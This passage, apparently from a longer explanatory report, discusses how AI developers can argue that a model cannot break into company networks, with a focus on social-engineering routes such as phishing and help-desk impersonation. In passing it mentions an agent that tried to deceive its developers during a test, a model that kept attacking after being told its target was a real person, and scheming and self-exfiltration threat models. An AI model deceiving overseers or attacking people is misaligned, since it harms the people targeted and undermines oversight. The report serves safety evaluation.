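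The same data allow a rough check of whether clicks were independent. Employees received about 7.5 emails each, and the average click rate was 12.7%. If every click had been independent, about 64% of employees would have clicked at least once over the eight months. The actual figure was 56%, because some people clicked repeatedly and others hardly ever, so the simple formula's estimate was moderately too high.

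The formula also treats the two routes as independent, although a company that patches its software quickly may well have a careful help desk too. The assumption matters little when one route is much easier than the other, because the chance of getting in is at least the larger of t and h and at most their sum. In the worked example, that puts it between about 0.867 and 0.877. If t and h were both 0.5, it could be anywhere from 0.5 to 1.

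A more serious error is to use a click rate for p. In the earlier invented phishing example, only 6% of clicks led to access. If the 2% in the worked example were a click rate, the same proportion would reduce p to 0.0012, h to about 0.11 and P to about 0.012. This value of P is a seventh of the original estimate, but still 12 times the figure for the technical route alone.

Click rates from simulations also leave out the chance that a message arrives. UCSD Health had to set its email system to let the test messages through. In each of two months, staff got this setting wrong for one group of employees, and the system quarantined nearly all of that group's test emails. An assessor who takes p from a simulation should therefore multiply it by the chance of delivery. The quarantines don't show that filters stop most real phishing, since a new message from an unfamiliar sender may look less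 suspicious than a training company's test.

The single value of s is a simplification too. An intruder who exploits a server and an intruder who gets a password reset begin in different parts of the network, with different permissions. If the intruder uses the access gained through a person whenever there is any, the formula becomes:

P = h × s_h + (1 − h) × t × s_t

where s_h is the chance of finishing after human entry and s_t the chance after technical entry. If an ordinary employee's account gives a 5% chance of finishing and a compromised server gives 20%, P in the worked example is about 0.044. The order would be reversed if the model persuaded an administrator.

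Finally, small trials can't show that h is low. After 100 failed attempts, p could still be 3%, and at that rate another 100 attempts would have a 95% chance of at least one success. To show that 100 attempts have less than a 1% chance of success, a developer would need to show that p is below about 0.01%, which takes roughly 30,000 attempts without a success. Few developers could run that many trials with real people, so it will usually be easier to show that s is small or that the campaign couldn't reach many people.

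### How far a target's defences lower the risk

Many companies try to lower p by training their staff. UCSD Health's exercise is good evidence of how well this works, because it randomly assigned people to be trained or not. From January to October 2023, it sent simulated phishing emails in eight rounds, on about one day a month. After Ho and colleagues removed inactive and temporary accounts, the data covered 19,789 employees in five groups. Employees who clicked on a link saw only an error page if they were in the control group, and a training page if they were in one of the other four. The training page was either static or interactive, and either general or about the email they had just fallen for.

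Across the ten emails, trained employees clicked an average of 1.7 percentage points less often than untrained ones (about 12.0% against 13.8%). After adjusting for the email, the month and each person's earlier clicks, Ho and colleagues estimated that training cut the odds of a click by 9.5%, with a plausible range of about 5% to 14%, so the effect is real but small. Training made almost no difference on the vacation-policy email, where about 31% of both groups clicked.

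One reason is that only people who clicked received the training, about 10% of staff in a typical month. Most of them ignored it, and more than half of the training sessions ended within 10 seconds. People who finished an interactive session had about 19% lower odds of clicking later, but they may have been more careful to begin with. The health system also required an annual security course, and employees who had taken it recently were no less likely to click than those who had taken it long before.

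Other trials give different estimates of the size of the effect. Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (2021), in *Phishing in Organizations*, followed more than 14,000 employees of one company for 15 months and found that this kind of training didn't make them more resilient, and could even make them more susceptible. *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025) reports a 52% reduction in susceptibility within six to eight months, but acknowledges that its design did not fully rule out other explanations. Click rates can fall simply because later emails are less convincing. Ho and colleagues compared trained and untrained people who had received the same emails, so their estimate is more reliable.

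The table shows the effect of several defences on the worked example, with t at 0.01 and s at 0.1 throughout. It assumes that training reduces access by the same proportion as it reduces clicks, and the figure for login protection is invented.

| Defence | p | n | h | P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.02 | 100 | 0.87 | 0.087 |
| Training, with the effect Ho and colleagues found | 0.018 | 100 | 0.84 | 0.084 |
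| Training, with the 52% reduction | 0.0096 | 100 | 0.62 | 0.062 |
| Staff stop the campaign after 10 attempts | 0.02 | 10 | 0.18 | 0.019 |
| Login protection defeats 19 of 20 successes | 0.001 | 100 | 0.10 | 0.010 |
| Login protection, and a stop after 10 attempts | 0.001 | 10 | 0.01 | 0.002 |

Even with the optimistic estimate for training, the intruder has a better than even chance of getting in, because they get 100 attempts. Stopping the campaign early helps much more than training. Lain and colleagues found that a large company can use its employees' reports to detect new phishing campaigns quickly, with an acceptable amount of extra work, and that employees keep reporting over long periods.

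That evidence concerns email, where many people receive similar messages at about the same time. A phone call reaches one person, and a company may not connect odd calls to three different offices. Stopping a campaign early also does little if the story is convincing. At the click rate of the vacation-policy email, 10 messages would produce at least one click about 97% of the time.

Login protection takes effect after someone has believed the message. Ordinary second checks often fail because an employee who types a password into a fake page may type in the login code too. Phishing-resistant logins, such as hardware security keys and passkeys, work only with the website where the employee registered them, so a fake page receives nothing the intruder can use on the real one.

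This should make fake login pages nearly useless, but it doesn't protect against an employee who runs a malicious program or approves a payment. An impostor can also get in without defeating the old key if the help desk will register a new one for anyone who sounds like an employee. Ho and colleagues counted only clicks, so their trial can't show how much access a better login would have prevented.

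Companies also apply login protection unevenly. Verizon found that only 23% of suppliers and service providers had fully fixed missing or badly configured multi-factor authentication on their cloud accounts. An intruder who can't get past a company's own login may be able to deceive one of its suppliers.

A call-back to the number on file protects the reset itself, but how much it lowers p depends on how often staff make the call. Suppose, again for illustration, that a caller convinces 20% of staff and that one in ten of those skips the check. Then p is 2%, and the chance that at least one of ten calls succeeds is about 18%. A system that blocks the reset until someone records the call-back should work better than a written rule, because staff can't make an exception for a persuasive caller. Both checks fail if the intruder first gets the number on file changed.

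### Defences describe the target, not the model

A developer might argue that its model couldn't get into a company because companies use security keys and call-back checks. Even if that is true, it is a claim about the environment where people will use the model. In the earlier example, the model has the same ability at the four companies where it fails as at the fifth, where it succeeds.

An inability claim has to hold even if the developer publishes the model and can no longer control where people use it. Attackers can also choose their targets. If they can find out which of the five companies has the lax help desk, at least one of 100 attempts there is almost certain to succeed, although the average across the five is only 20%. And defences change for reasons unrelated to the model, for example when a company moves its help desk to a contractor.

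*MATRA* (2026), a method for assessing attacks on AI agents, compares the attacker's capability with the skill an attack requires, and separately estimates how likely the attack is to succeed given the target's security controls. An evaluator could treat deception the same way, by measuring how often a model gets a reset from a help desk with no special rules and then how far a call-back check reduces that rate. The first number would still be useful to someone whose help desk works differently.

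*MATRA* also assesses risk in two ways, by the easiest path alone and by all feasible paths together. In the formula, the first corresponds to the larger of t and h, and the second to the whole expression in square brackets. The two values are nearly equal in the worked example, where a defender who improved only the software would hardly reduce the risk.

The other terms depend on the target too. A value of t from one cyber range reflects how well its designers secured the software, and s reflects how they divided the network. An assessor can still use these numbers, but needs to know which target each one describes before multiplying them.

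### What published risk models do about people

Several groups have published quantitative models of AI-enabled cyberattacks since late 2025. Most include a human step but have little evidence for estimating it.

The most detailed models are the nine in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025). Each combines an attacker, a target and a method, and multiplies the number of attackers, how often they attack, their chance of success and the damage they do. When either of two techniques would be enough and the attacker can try both, the models use P(A) + P(B) − P(A)P(B), the same as the expression in square brackets above. They use a different rule when the attacker can try only one. This distinction also matters for the two routes, because an intruder who sets off an alarm with a failed exploit may not get a chance to try by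 phone.

Two of the nine models begin with phishing. In one, an amateur gets into a mailbox and alters an invoice. In the other, a small group tricks people into installing an infostealer and sells the stolen logins. Both ransomware models begin with a flaw in a web application, so neither covers an attack like the one on M&S, which started with impersonation.

The main weakness is how the models estimate AI's contribution. Murray and colleagues based it on scores from two sets of technical tests: Cybench, which has 40 capture-the-flag tasks, and BountyBench, which has 40 real software flaws. They used these scores even for the human steps, and they list the lack of social engineering benchmarks as a limitation. GPT-4o illustrates the problem. In 2024 it solved only 12.5% of the Cybench tasks, but that same year a tool built on it researched the recipients for Heiding and colleagues' successful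 phishing emails.

The estimates apparently drew on more than the benchmark scores. Invoice fraud had the largest increase in risk from the AI systems of 2025 among the nine risk models, and the reasons given included personalised emails, which neither benchmark tests. But a language model produced these estimates by playing five different experts, and one human expert checked them for implausible values. Human experts made estimates for only one of the nine risk models, the ransomware attack on smaller companies. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures to make decisions. Their risk models also leave out how defenders might respond, which would change p and n in the formula above.

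In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) try to translate AI companies' different cyber thresholds into a common unit, expected harm per year. They combine the two routes, phishing and exploited vulnerabilities, into one chance of initial access, 1 − (1 − p_phish)(1 − p_vuln), and multiply it by the chance of completing each later step.

Anterola and colleagues take their main evidence of AI capability from tests on a 32-step range. The range fixes the entry point so that results are comparable, so those tests can't supply a value for phishing. Anterola and colleagues state that all their parameter values are their own illustrative assumptions and that they ignore correlations between stages.

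Anyone who combines such a formula with a count of attacks must also define an attack. If 100 emails to one company count as a single attack and p is 0.02, the attack has a 0.87 probability of success. If each email counts as an attack, the same campaign yields two expected successes, although the second may add little harm once the intruder is inside. Murray and colleagues separate campaigns from attacks for this reason.

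Of these studies, only *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) makes the human step its main subject. It uses phishing as the case study for a method based on Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of linked variables in which the probability of each depends on the ones leading into it. Such a network could include a variable for whether a company has a call-back check and link it to every call an intruder makes, which would avoid the simple formula's false assumption that the calls are independent. The paper shows how to break phishing risk down into variables that evaluators can measure, but it doesn't propose a definitive threshold. A developer who used the method would still have to find out how often the AI model succeeds.

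Google DeepMind evaluates attackers' costs rather than their chance of success, which leads to a different term of the formula. Rodriguez and colleagues concluded in 2025 that the models of the time mainly gave attackers more speed and scale, without enabling disruptive change. For the human route, more scale means a larger n. In the worked example, going from 10 messages to 100 raises h from 0.18 to 0.87, even though the model is no better at deceiving anyone.

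## Write the claim and test it for gaps

After estimating both routes, a developer still has to write the conclusion so that somebody else can check it. The 2024 cyber template by Goemans and colleagues is the most detailed published model for doing this. They wrote it for an imaginary AI system, and AISI calls it a proof of concept. Researchers still use it as the standard example of a cyber inability argument, for example in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026).

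### How the template works

The template breaks a broad claim into narrower ones until test results can support them. The broadest claim, the objective, is that the AI system poses no unacceptable risk. Goemans and colleagues state it in words rather than as a number because they think nobody can yet reliably link test scores to a numerical risk. One narrower claim is that the system poses no unacceptable cyber risk. The template splits cyberattacks into conventional ones, which use techniques already seen in practice, and novel ones, which use AI in ways nobody yet knows. Developers test for conventional attacks before release and monitor for novel ones afterwards.

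The developer lists risk models to cover conventional attacks. The attackers fall into seven tiers, from a novice without technical skills to a well-resourced state. Their methods include exploiting vulnerabilities, spearphishing and writing malware, and their targets range from poorly defended ones to hardened national infrastructure.

The developer then chooses proxy tasks for each risk model. Goemans and colleagues work through only one, in which a non-expert uses the system to attack critical infrastructure. They use one set of capture-the-flag tasks for finding flaws and another for exploiting them. The claim fails if the system raises the non-expert to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice, who has one to three years of professional experience. To set the passing score, evaluators estimate or measure how well people at each level do on the tasks with only an internet search.

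In the evaluation step, the developer runs the tasks and argues that the elicitation was good enough. To cover the most skilled attackers, the developer must keep improving the prompts, tools and further training until the gains become small. Goemans and colleagues attach defeaters, or reasons the argument might fail, throughout the argument. For example, evaluators under commercial pressure may pick tasks that the system does badly.

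Spearphishing appears in the list of methods and in the glossary, but has no proxy task. The glossary defines it as using personalised information to manipulate people into "revealing sensitive information". A test built from that definition could miss attacks like those on the Co-op, XZ Utils and Arup, in which people did something for the intruder instead of revealing a secret.

The attacker tiers leave another gap. Goemans and colleagues define uplift as a rise to a higher tier, and the tiers mostly describe technical skill and resources. If a model lets a fraudster with no technical skill make convincing phone calls in five languages, the fraudster becomes more dangerous but may stay in the lowest tier.

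### The easiest attack

Goemans and colleagues tell developers to evaluate at least the "easiest" risk models, meaning those in which the least sophisticated capabilities could cause harm. They reason that a system that can't manage these is unlikely to be a serious concern elsewhere. Developers then don't have to test every combination of attacker, method and target.

The rule works only if the developer identifies the easiest attack correctly. Suppose two attacks on a company differ only in their first step, with one beginning with an exploit and the other with a phone call to the help desk. The attack with the easier first step is then easier overall. In 2024, models were already deceiving people in trials but couldn't complete AISI's expert hacking tasks. The phone call was therefore probably the easier way into a company with a careless help desk, though nobody had tested a model on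 real accounts. A developer who tested only exploits would have broken the template's rule, and the conclusion wouldn't follow even if every test result were correct.

Testing only deception wouldn't solve the problem. The rule assumes that attacks can be ranked on one scale of difficulty, but a model may be very good at hacking and bad at deceiving people over the phone, or the reverse. The developer should therefore find the easiest risk model for each route and test both.

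The choice of target matters too. The worked example pairs a low-skilled attacker with critical infrastructure, although a soft target would be easier to attack. Attacking a soft target might also do less harm, so the developer has to decide which harms count before judging which attack is easiest.

The template has a place for this decision, because the developer must also justify the choice of risk models. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) similarly treats risk models as evidence that a developer has identified all the key hazards. Goemans and colleagues list only one defeater here, that governments may keep some methods of attack secret. Social engineering isn't secret, so developers need to add another defeater, that the list of risk models may leave out access through people.

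### Criticism from safety engineers

In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) compare AI safety cases with those in industries such as aerospace and nuclear power. They point out that Goemans and colleagues give evidence for the claim about novel attacks but no argument connecting the evidence to the claim.

This notation could hide a gap. A developer might call fluent AI phone calls a novel attack and rely on monitoring after release instead of testing for them. Criminals already use voice phishing, so it is a conventional attack under the template's definitions, and the developer has to test for it.

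Feakins and colleagues also object to arguing that a system is safe because tests at release found nothing wrong. They write that aircraft are safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout development, not because test planes don't crash. They warn against "paper safety", in which a safety case only confirms what an organisation has already decided.

The objection applies well to social engineering. A company that trains a model to sell by phone is making it better at persuading strangers, long before anyone tests it for release. The safety case should cover the decision to train it this way. Goemans and colleagues wrote their template for deployment decisions, though, and they require a procedure for revising the case when circumstances change.

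### Uplift and absolute ability

The evidence a claim needs depends on whether the concern is misuse or a model acting on its own. For misuse, the relevant quantity is uplift:

uplift = P(attacker succeeds with the model) − P(attacker succeeds without it)

The absolute ability of a model acting on its own is P(model succeeds). Suppose, for illustration, that a criminal group has a 60% chance of getting into a company without the model and 62% with it, while the model alone has a 40% chance. The uplift is 2 percentage points, but the model's absolute ability is 40%, however skilled the group is.

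Criminals can already write a plausible email or buy a stolen login at little cost, so a model that writes emails may add little to their success. This weakens the concern about misuse. It doesn't affect the concern about a model acting on its own, because that model would be an additional attacker.

Even for misuse, the developer has to consider the number of attempts as well as the success rate. For example, a caller who makes 20 calls a day and gets a password reset on 10% of them gets two resets a day. A model that succeeds on only 5% of calls but makes 400 a day gets 20 resets, ten times as many. Goemans and colleagues leave such increases in the number of attacks to further research.

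Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that skilled attackers may prefer to act directly rather than spend effort on a weaker model, unless the model saves them enough money or allows large-scale automation.

The developer also has to say what "without the model" means. Goemans and colleagues compare the AI system with people who have only internet search. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) compares its model with other AI models. It reports that the security firm Orange Cyberdefense Switzerland found the model of limited use for attacks and well below other common open-weight models, which anyone can download. The firm also found that the model didn't follow output formats reliably enough to automate attacks. The Apertus safety team saw no reason in these results to block the release.

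This is a reasonable argument about misuse, since an attacker can download a better model. It is much weaker for social engineering, because a fraudster can read a badly formatted reply aloud or paste it into an email. It also doesn't apply to a model acting on its own, and it could become circular if every developer justified a release by pointing to the others.

Barnett and Thiergart explain that for misuse, evaluators need to elicit only the abilities that human attackers could bring out. But a model acting on its own might use abilities that the evaluators never discovered. Goemans and colleagues left such models to future work, calling the threat speculative. That choice has been harder to justify since July 2026, when an agent tried to deceive real developers during a test.

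### Three claims a developer can defend

Once the developer has chosen the threat, one of three wordings may fit.

| Claim | What the developer states | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Exploitation only | The model can't find or exploit software flaws well enough to cause the harm | Technical tests with strong elicitation |
| Access by any means | The model can't get into the target by either route | Technical tests, and tests on people |
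| Assumed entry | The model can't cause the harm even if someone gives it a working login | Tests that start inside the network |

The exploitation-only claim is the easiest to support, since it needs only the kind of tests that developers already run. But it isn't enough to conclude that a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. Goemans and colleagues mark some parts of a full safety case as out of scope, and a developer could mark the human route the same way, so readers can see that nobody has covered it. The limit should be in the claim itself. "The model cannot get into a company's network by exploiting software" is harder to misquote than "the model cannot get into a company's network" with the limit in a footnote.

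A claim about access by any means gives the most assurance but needs by far the most evidence. The developer has to specify the target, the number of attempts and the period, and test every kind of deception that the risk model includes. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* shows how to structure such a claim. Its argument that a model won't copy its own weights out of the company has one sub-claim about manipulating people and another about cyberattacks.

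The example there sets a limit of one chance in a million per year. Trials on people alone could not establish that, because it would take about three million attempts without a success. The developer would have to combine trials with other reasons, such as the model having no way to contact people.

The claim that a capable language model cannot gain access by any means is probably false. In 2024, an AI caller already got made-up passwords from some participants who had been warned, so the developer of a much newer model would have to explain why real employees would do better. The claim is more realistic for a small model that can't sustain a conversation.

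### The assumed-entry test

In the assumed-entry claim, the developer concedes that the intruder gets in and argues that the model fails afterwards. This sets the chance of entry to 1 in the formula for combining the two routes, so the chance of a successful attack equals the chance of finishing it once inside. The developer therefore doesn't need to test how many employees the model could deceive into letting it in.

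Security testers call this kind of exercise an assumed breach, and researchers already run it on language models. *Can LLMs Hack Enterprise Networks?* (2026) is a replication report on tests, published in 2025, in which Happe and Cito told models to collect as many user accounts as they could in a Windows company network.

In *Autonomous Adversary* (2026), the attacker starts on one workstation with low permissions and tries to open a protected resource. It has to explore the network, obtain other credentials, gain higher permissions and move to other machines. One scenario needs a single chain of moves, and a harder one needs several. Both end once the attacker has checked that it can open the resource and removed its traces, so a developer who claims that a model can't carry out a ransomware attack needs a test that continues until the servers are encrypted.

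Each test run should start with an account that a deceived person could supply. If an intruder might talk a help desk into resetting an administrator's password, some runs have to start with an administrator's login. Others could start with the account of an ordinary employee or an outside supplier.

The model may also try to deceive people after it gets in. To allow for this without measuring how persuasive the model is, evaluators can add simulated staff who grant every request that a real person in their job could grant. If the model still can't finish the attack, its failure doesn't depend on how sceptical the staff are. The test is deliberately easier than a real attack, which gives an inability claim the margin of safety it needs.

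Weak elicitation can undermine this test as easily as any other. In *Autonomous Active Directory Exploitation via Multi-Model Harness Orchestration*, dos Santos (2026) used software that coordinates specialised AI agents and has models vote on the results. He reports that it substantially outperformed language models used without such structure when attacking a deliberately vulnerable practice network of five virtual machines. This is one independent researcher's result on one network, so the size of the advantage elsewhere is uncertain, but it is still a good reason not to base an assumed-entry claim on a model used without supporting software.

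The claim has three important limits:

- It doesn't cover harm that the deceived person carries out, such as Arup's payments.
- It gives little assurance about a skilled criminal group, which can do the later steps itself and needs the model only for the phone calls.
- Some models can already finish an attack on a weakly defended network, as Claude Mythos Preview sometimes did on AISI's simulated one.

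The developer of a model like Mythos Preview could make the claim only about better-defended networks, and only after testing it on them.

### Rewriting an overbroad claim

A developer might write, "Our model cannot break into computer systems", and cite a low score on capture-the-flag tasks. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett et al., 2026) shows what to look for when checking such a claim. Six reviewers spent about a day a week for three months on Google DeepMind's argument that Gemini 2.5 Pro couldn't cause severe harm by covertly pursuing its own aims.

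The reviewers found the main claim too vague because it didn't specify what counted as severe harm, whether "the model" included its tools and memory, or how long the claim would hold. The test results were moderate evidence that the model did badly on the tested tasks, but only weak evidence that it lacked the ability in real use. The reviewers had little contact with Google DeepMind and couldn't tell whether the company had relied on the case for a decision or meant it as research.

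The reviewers also looked for counterexamples. Google DeepMind had assumed that severe harm required great stealth, and the reviewers cited the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024, in which a faulty update crashed 8.5 million computers without anyone hiding anything. Similarly, the Co-op intrusion is a counterexample to the claim that a model can't break in because it can't exploit software, since the intruders didn't need to.

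A more defensible version of the claim, for an imaginary model, might read:

> Model A, version 2.1, acting alone with the tools listed in the test report and no safeguards, cannot encrypt a company's servers or copy its customer database within 72 hours of receiving an employee's login. The model did neither in 600 runs on three simulated networks, with no active defenders and with simulated staff who granted every request within their authority. This claim does not cover people who use the model as a tool, or payments and disclosures that a deceived person makes directly. It expires on 31 March 2027.

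This claim is longer and less impressive, but a reader can check each part. With no successes in 600 runs, the true success rate on those networks is probably below 0.5%. The developer still has to argue that the networks resemble real ones, though the simulation is easier than most real attacks because it has no defenders and its staff are compliant. Misuse and fraud need separate claims.

### Defeaters

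The developer should state the weaknesses that remain in the rewritten claim. *Defeater Cards* (2026) recommends recording the reason for each defeater, the assumption behind it and how badly it could damage the argument. If the developer dismisses a defeater, the record should explain why. The paper also warns of "confidence-inflating" defeaters, presumably doubts so easy to answer that listing them only makes a case look rigorous.

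**Untested channels.** The 600 runs test only the channels in the simulated networks. If the networks had email but no telephones, the model could not call anyone. Having staff grant every written request partly makes up for this, but it doesn't cover a call to a supplier outside the simulation. The developer should list the channels available in the test beside those available in real use, and explain each difference.

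**Weak elicitation.** Barnett and Thiergart give an example from 2024 in which GPT-4 Turbo was tested on a benchmark of buffer overflows, a type of memory error. It first exploited only 5% of the flaws. With better supporting software, it exploited 71% on a single attempt and 100% when it could try repeatedly. They conclude that tests can show the minimum a model can do, but can't establish an upper limit.

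If they are right, no inability claim is certain, and a developer can only make one more credible through strong elicitation and a wide margin. The same problem applies to tests of deception. Goemans and colleagues note that states may have better training data than evaluators, and criminals may similarly have recordings of successful calls. An evaluator who gives the model no facts about the target is testing it with less information than a prepared intruder would have.

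**Refusals can be mistaken for inability.** If a model refuses 90 of 100 requests to impersonate an employee and succeeds in 5 of the other 10, a reported success rate of 5% leaves out that it succeeded in half of its attempts. Evaluators should count refusals separately and, where possible, test a version of the model without safety training.

**Many attempts.** The results of the 600 runs are compatible with a true success rate of 0.5%. At that rate, a model that attacked 100 similar companies independently would have about a 39% chance of succeeding at least once. The claim should therefore state how many attempts it covers, or the developer should run enough tests to establish a much lower upper limit on the success rate.

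**Newer models.** The claim covers version 2.1, but the company will presumably try to make the next version better at holding conversations and using computers. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* raises this problem about Gemini, because some abilities that could undermine the safety case also make a product more useful. The reviewers recommend stating in advance what behaviour would invalidate the case.

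The number of defeaters matters as well as their seriousness. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, examined a seven-part fragment of Goemans and colleagues' template. If the parts are independent and the conclusion needs all of them, a developer would have to be about 99.3% confident in each part to be 95% confident in the conclusion (0.993^7 ≈ 0.95).

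If the developer is 99.3% confident in each of six parts but only 60% confident that it has covered every important way in, its overall confidence is about 58%. More hacking tests can't raise that above 60%, because a conclusion that depends on every part can't be more certain than the weakest one.

Barrett, Fox and colleagues also had a language model play expert panels and estimate how likely eight of the template's defeaters were to hold. It put seven of them between 62% and 73%. These estimates are rough, and the researchers expected further work to reduce many of the problems. None of the eight defeaters was that evaluators had left out social engineering.

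### What should reopen the claim

Some events should make the developer revisit the claim before it expires:

| Event | What to check again |
|---|---|
| The company releases a new version, or trains the model further for sales or customer service | Every test |
| The model gets a phone line, an email account or a way to pay people | Untested channels |
| Someone publishes better software for running models as attackers | Elicitation |
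| A model with similar scores carries out a real intrusion | Whether the test networks resemble real ones |
| Running the model becomes much cheaper | The number of attempts |

Goemans and colleagues would attach two procedures to the safety case, one for revising it and one for taking the system offline quickly in an emergency. They add that companies have strong incentives not to withdraw a product. An expiry date on the claim helps a little, because the company then has to act to keep the claim rather than to drop it.

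If the company publishes the model's weights, it can't take them back. Other people can add a voice or train the model further, and the company may never hear about it. The original claim therefore has to allow for foreseeable improvements, so it needs a larger margin than a claim about a model that runs only on the company's own servers.

### When no inability claim is left

A single success refutes an absolute claim that a model cannot break in, but the argument for inability weakens before that. AISI advises less confidence in the argument as test results approach the level at which a system would need stronger protection, because small errors in the tests or thresholds then matter more.

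A developer can no longer argue that a model is unable to carry out or help with a social engineering attack if the model can get what the attacker needs from people, and either the model or the user can finish the attack or the deceived person finishes it. This is true even if the model has a low hacking score. The developer then has to argue from safeguards or from the model's behaviour.

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) sketches the safeguards argument, in which the developer claims that the protected model doesn't raise the risk of a large-scale harm above a threshold. It gives the developer one month to notice a growing risk and respond, a figure it calls an arbitrary placeholder. A one-month response may be enough to limit the total harm from many users over a year, but it is far too slow to stop a single intrusion like the Co-op's.

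Safeguards against deception also have to cover more than single messages, because a request for a password reset is harmless when it comes from a real employee. A developer could limit how many strangers an account may contact, verify the identity of users who make phone calls, or look for users who take on several identities. It would then have to test whether determined users can get around these safeguards.

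For a model acting on its own, the developer can restrict whom it contacts or show that it behaves well when it could do harm. If people review the model's actions, the developer also has to show that it can't deceive them, which is part of the original inability claim. The behavioural argument needs evidence from situations where deception would help the model reach its goal. Mythos 5 would fail such a test, since it kept attacking even when the researchers told it the target was a real person.

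Companies that build another company's model into their products need to know which of these arguments they are relying on. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, report that developers don't currently give these customers safety cases for the model itself that the customers could use to build their own. A customer who knows only that the model "cannot break into systems" can't tell whether to limit its phone calls.

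Safeguards are of little use once a company has published a model's weights, because anyone who downloads the weights can remove them. Evidence of good behaviour is also weak, because further training can change how the model behaves. If an open model can deceive people into giving access, its developer can still argue that other available models deceive people just as well, but this argument applies only to misuse. Otherwise the developer has to accept the risk openly or keep the weights private.
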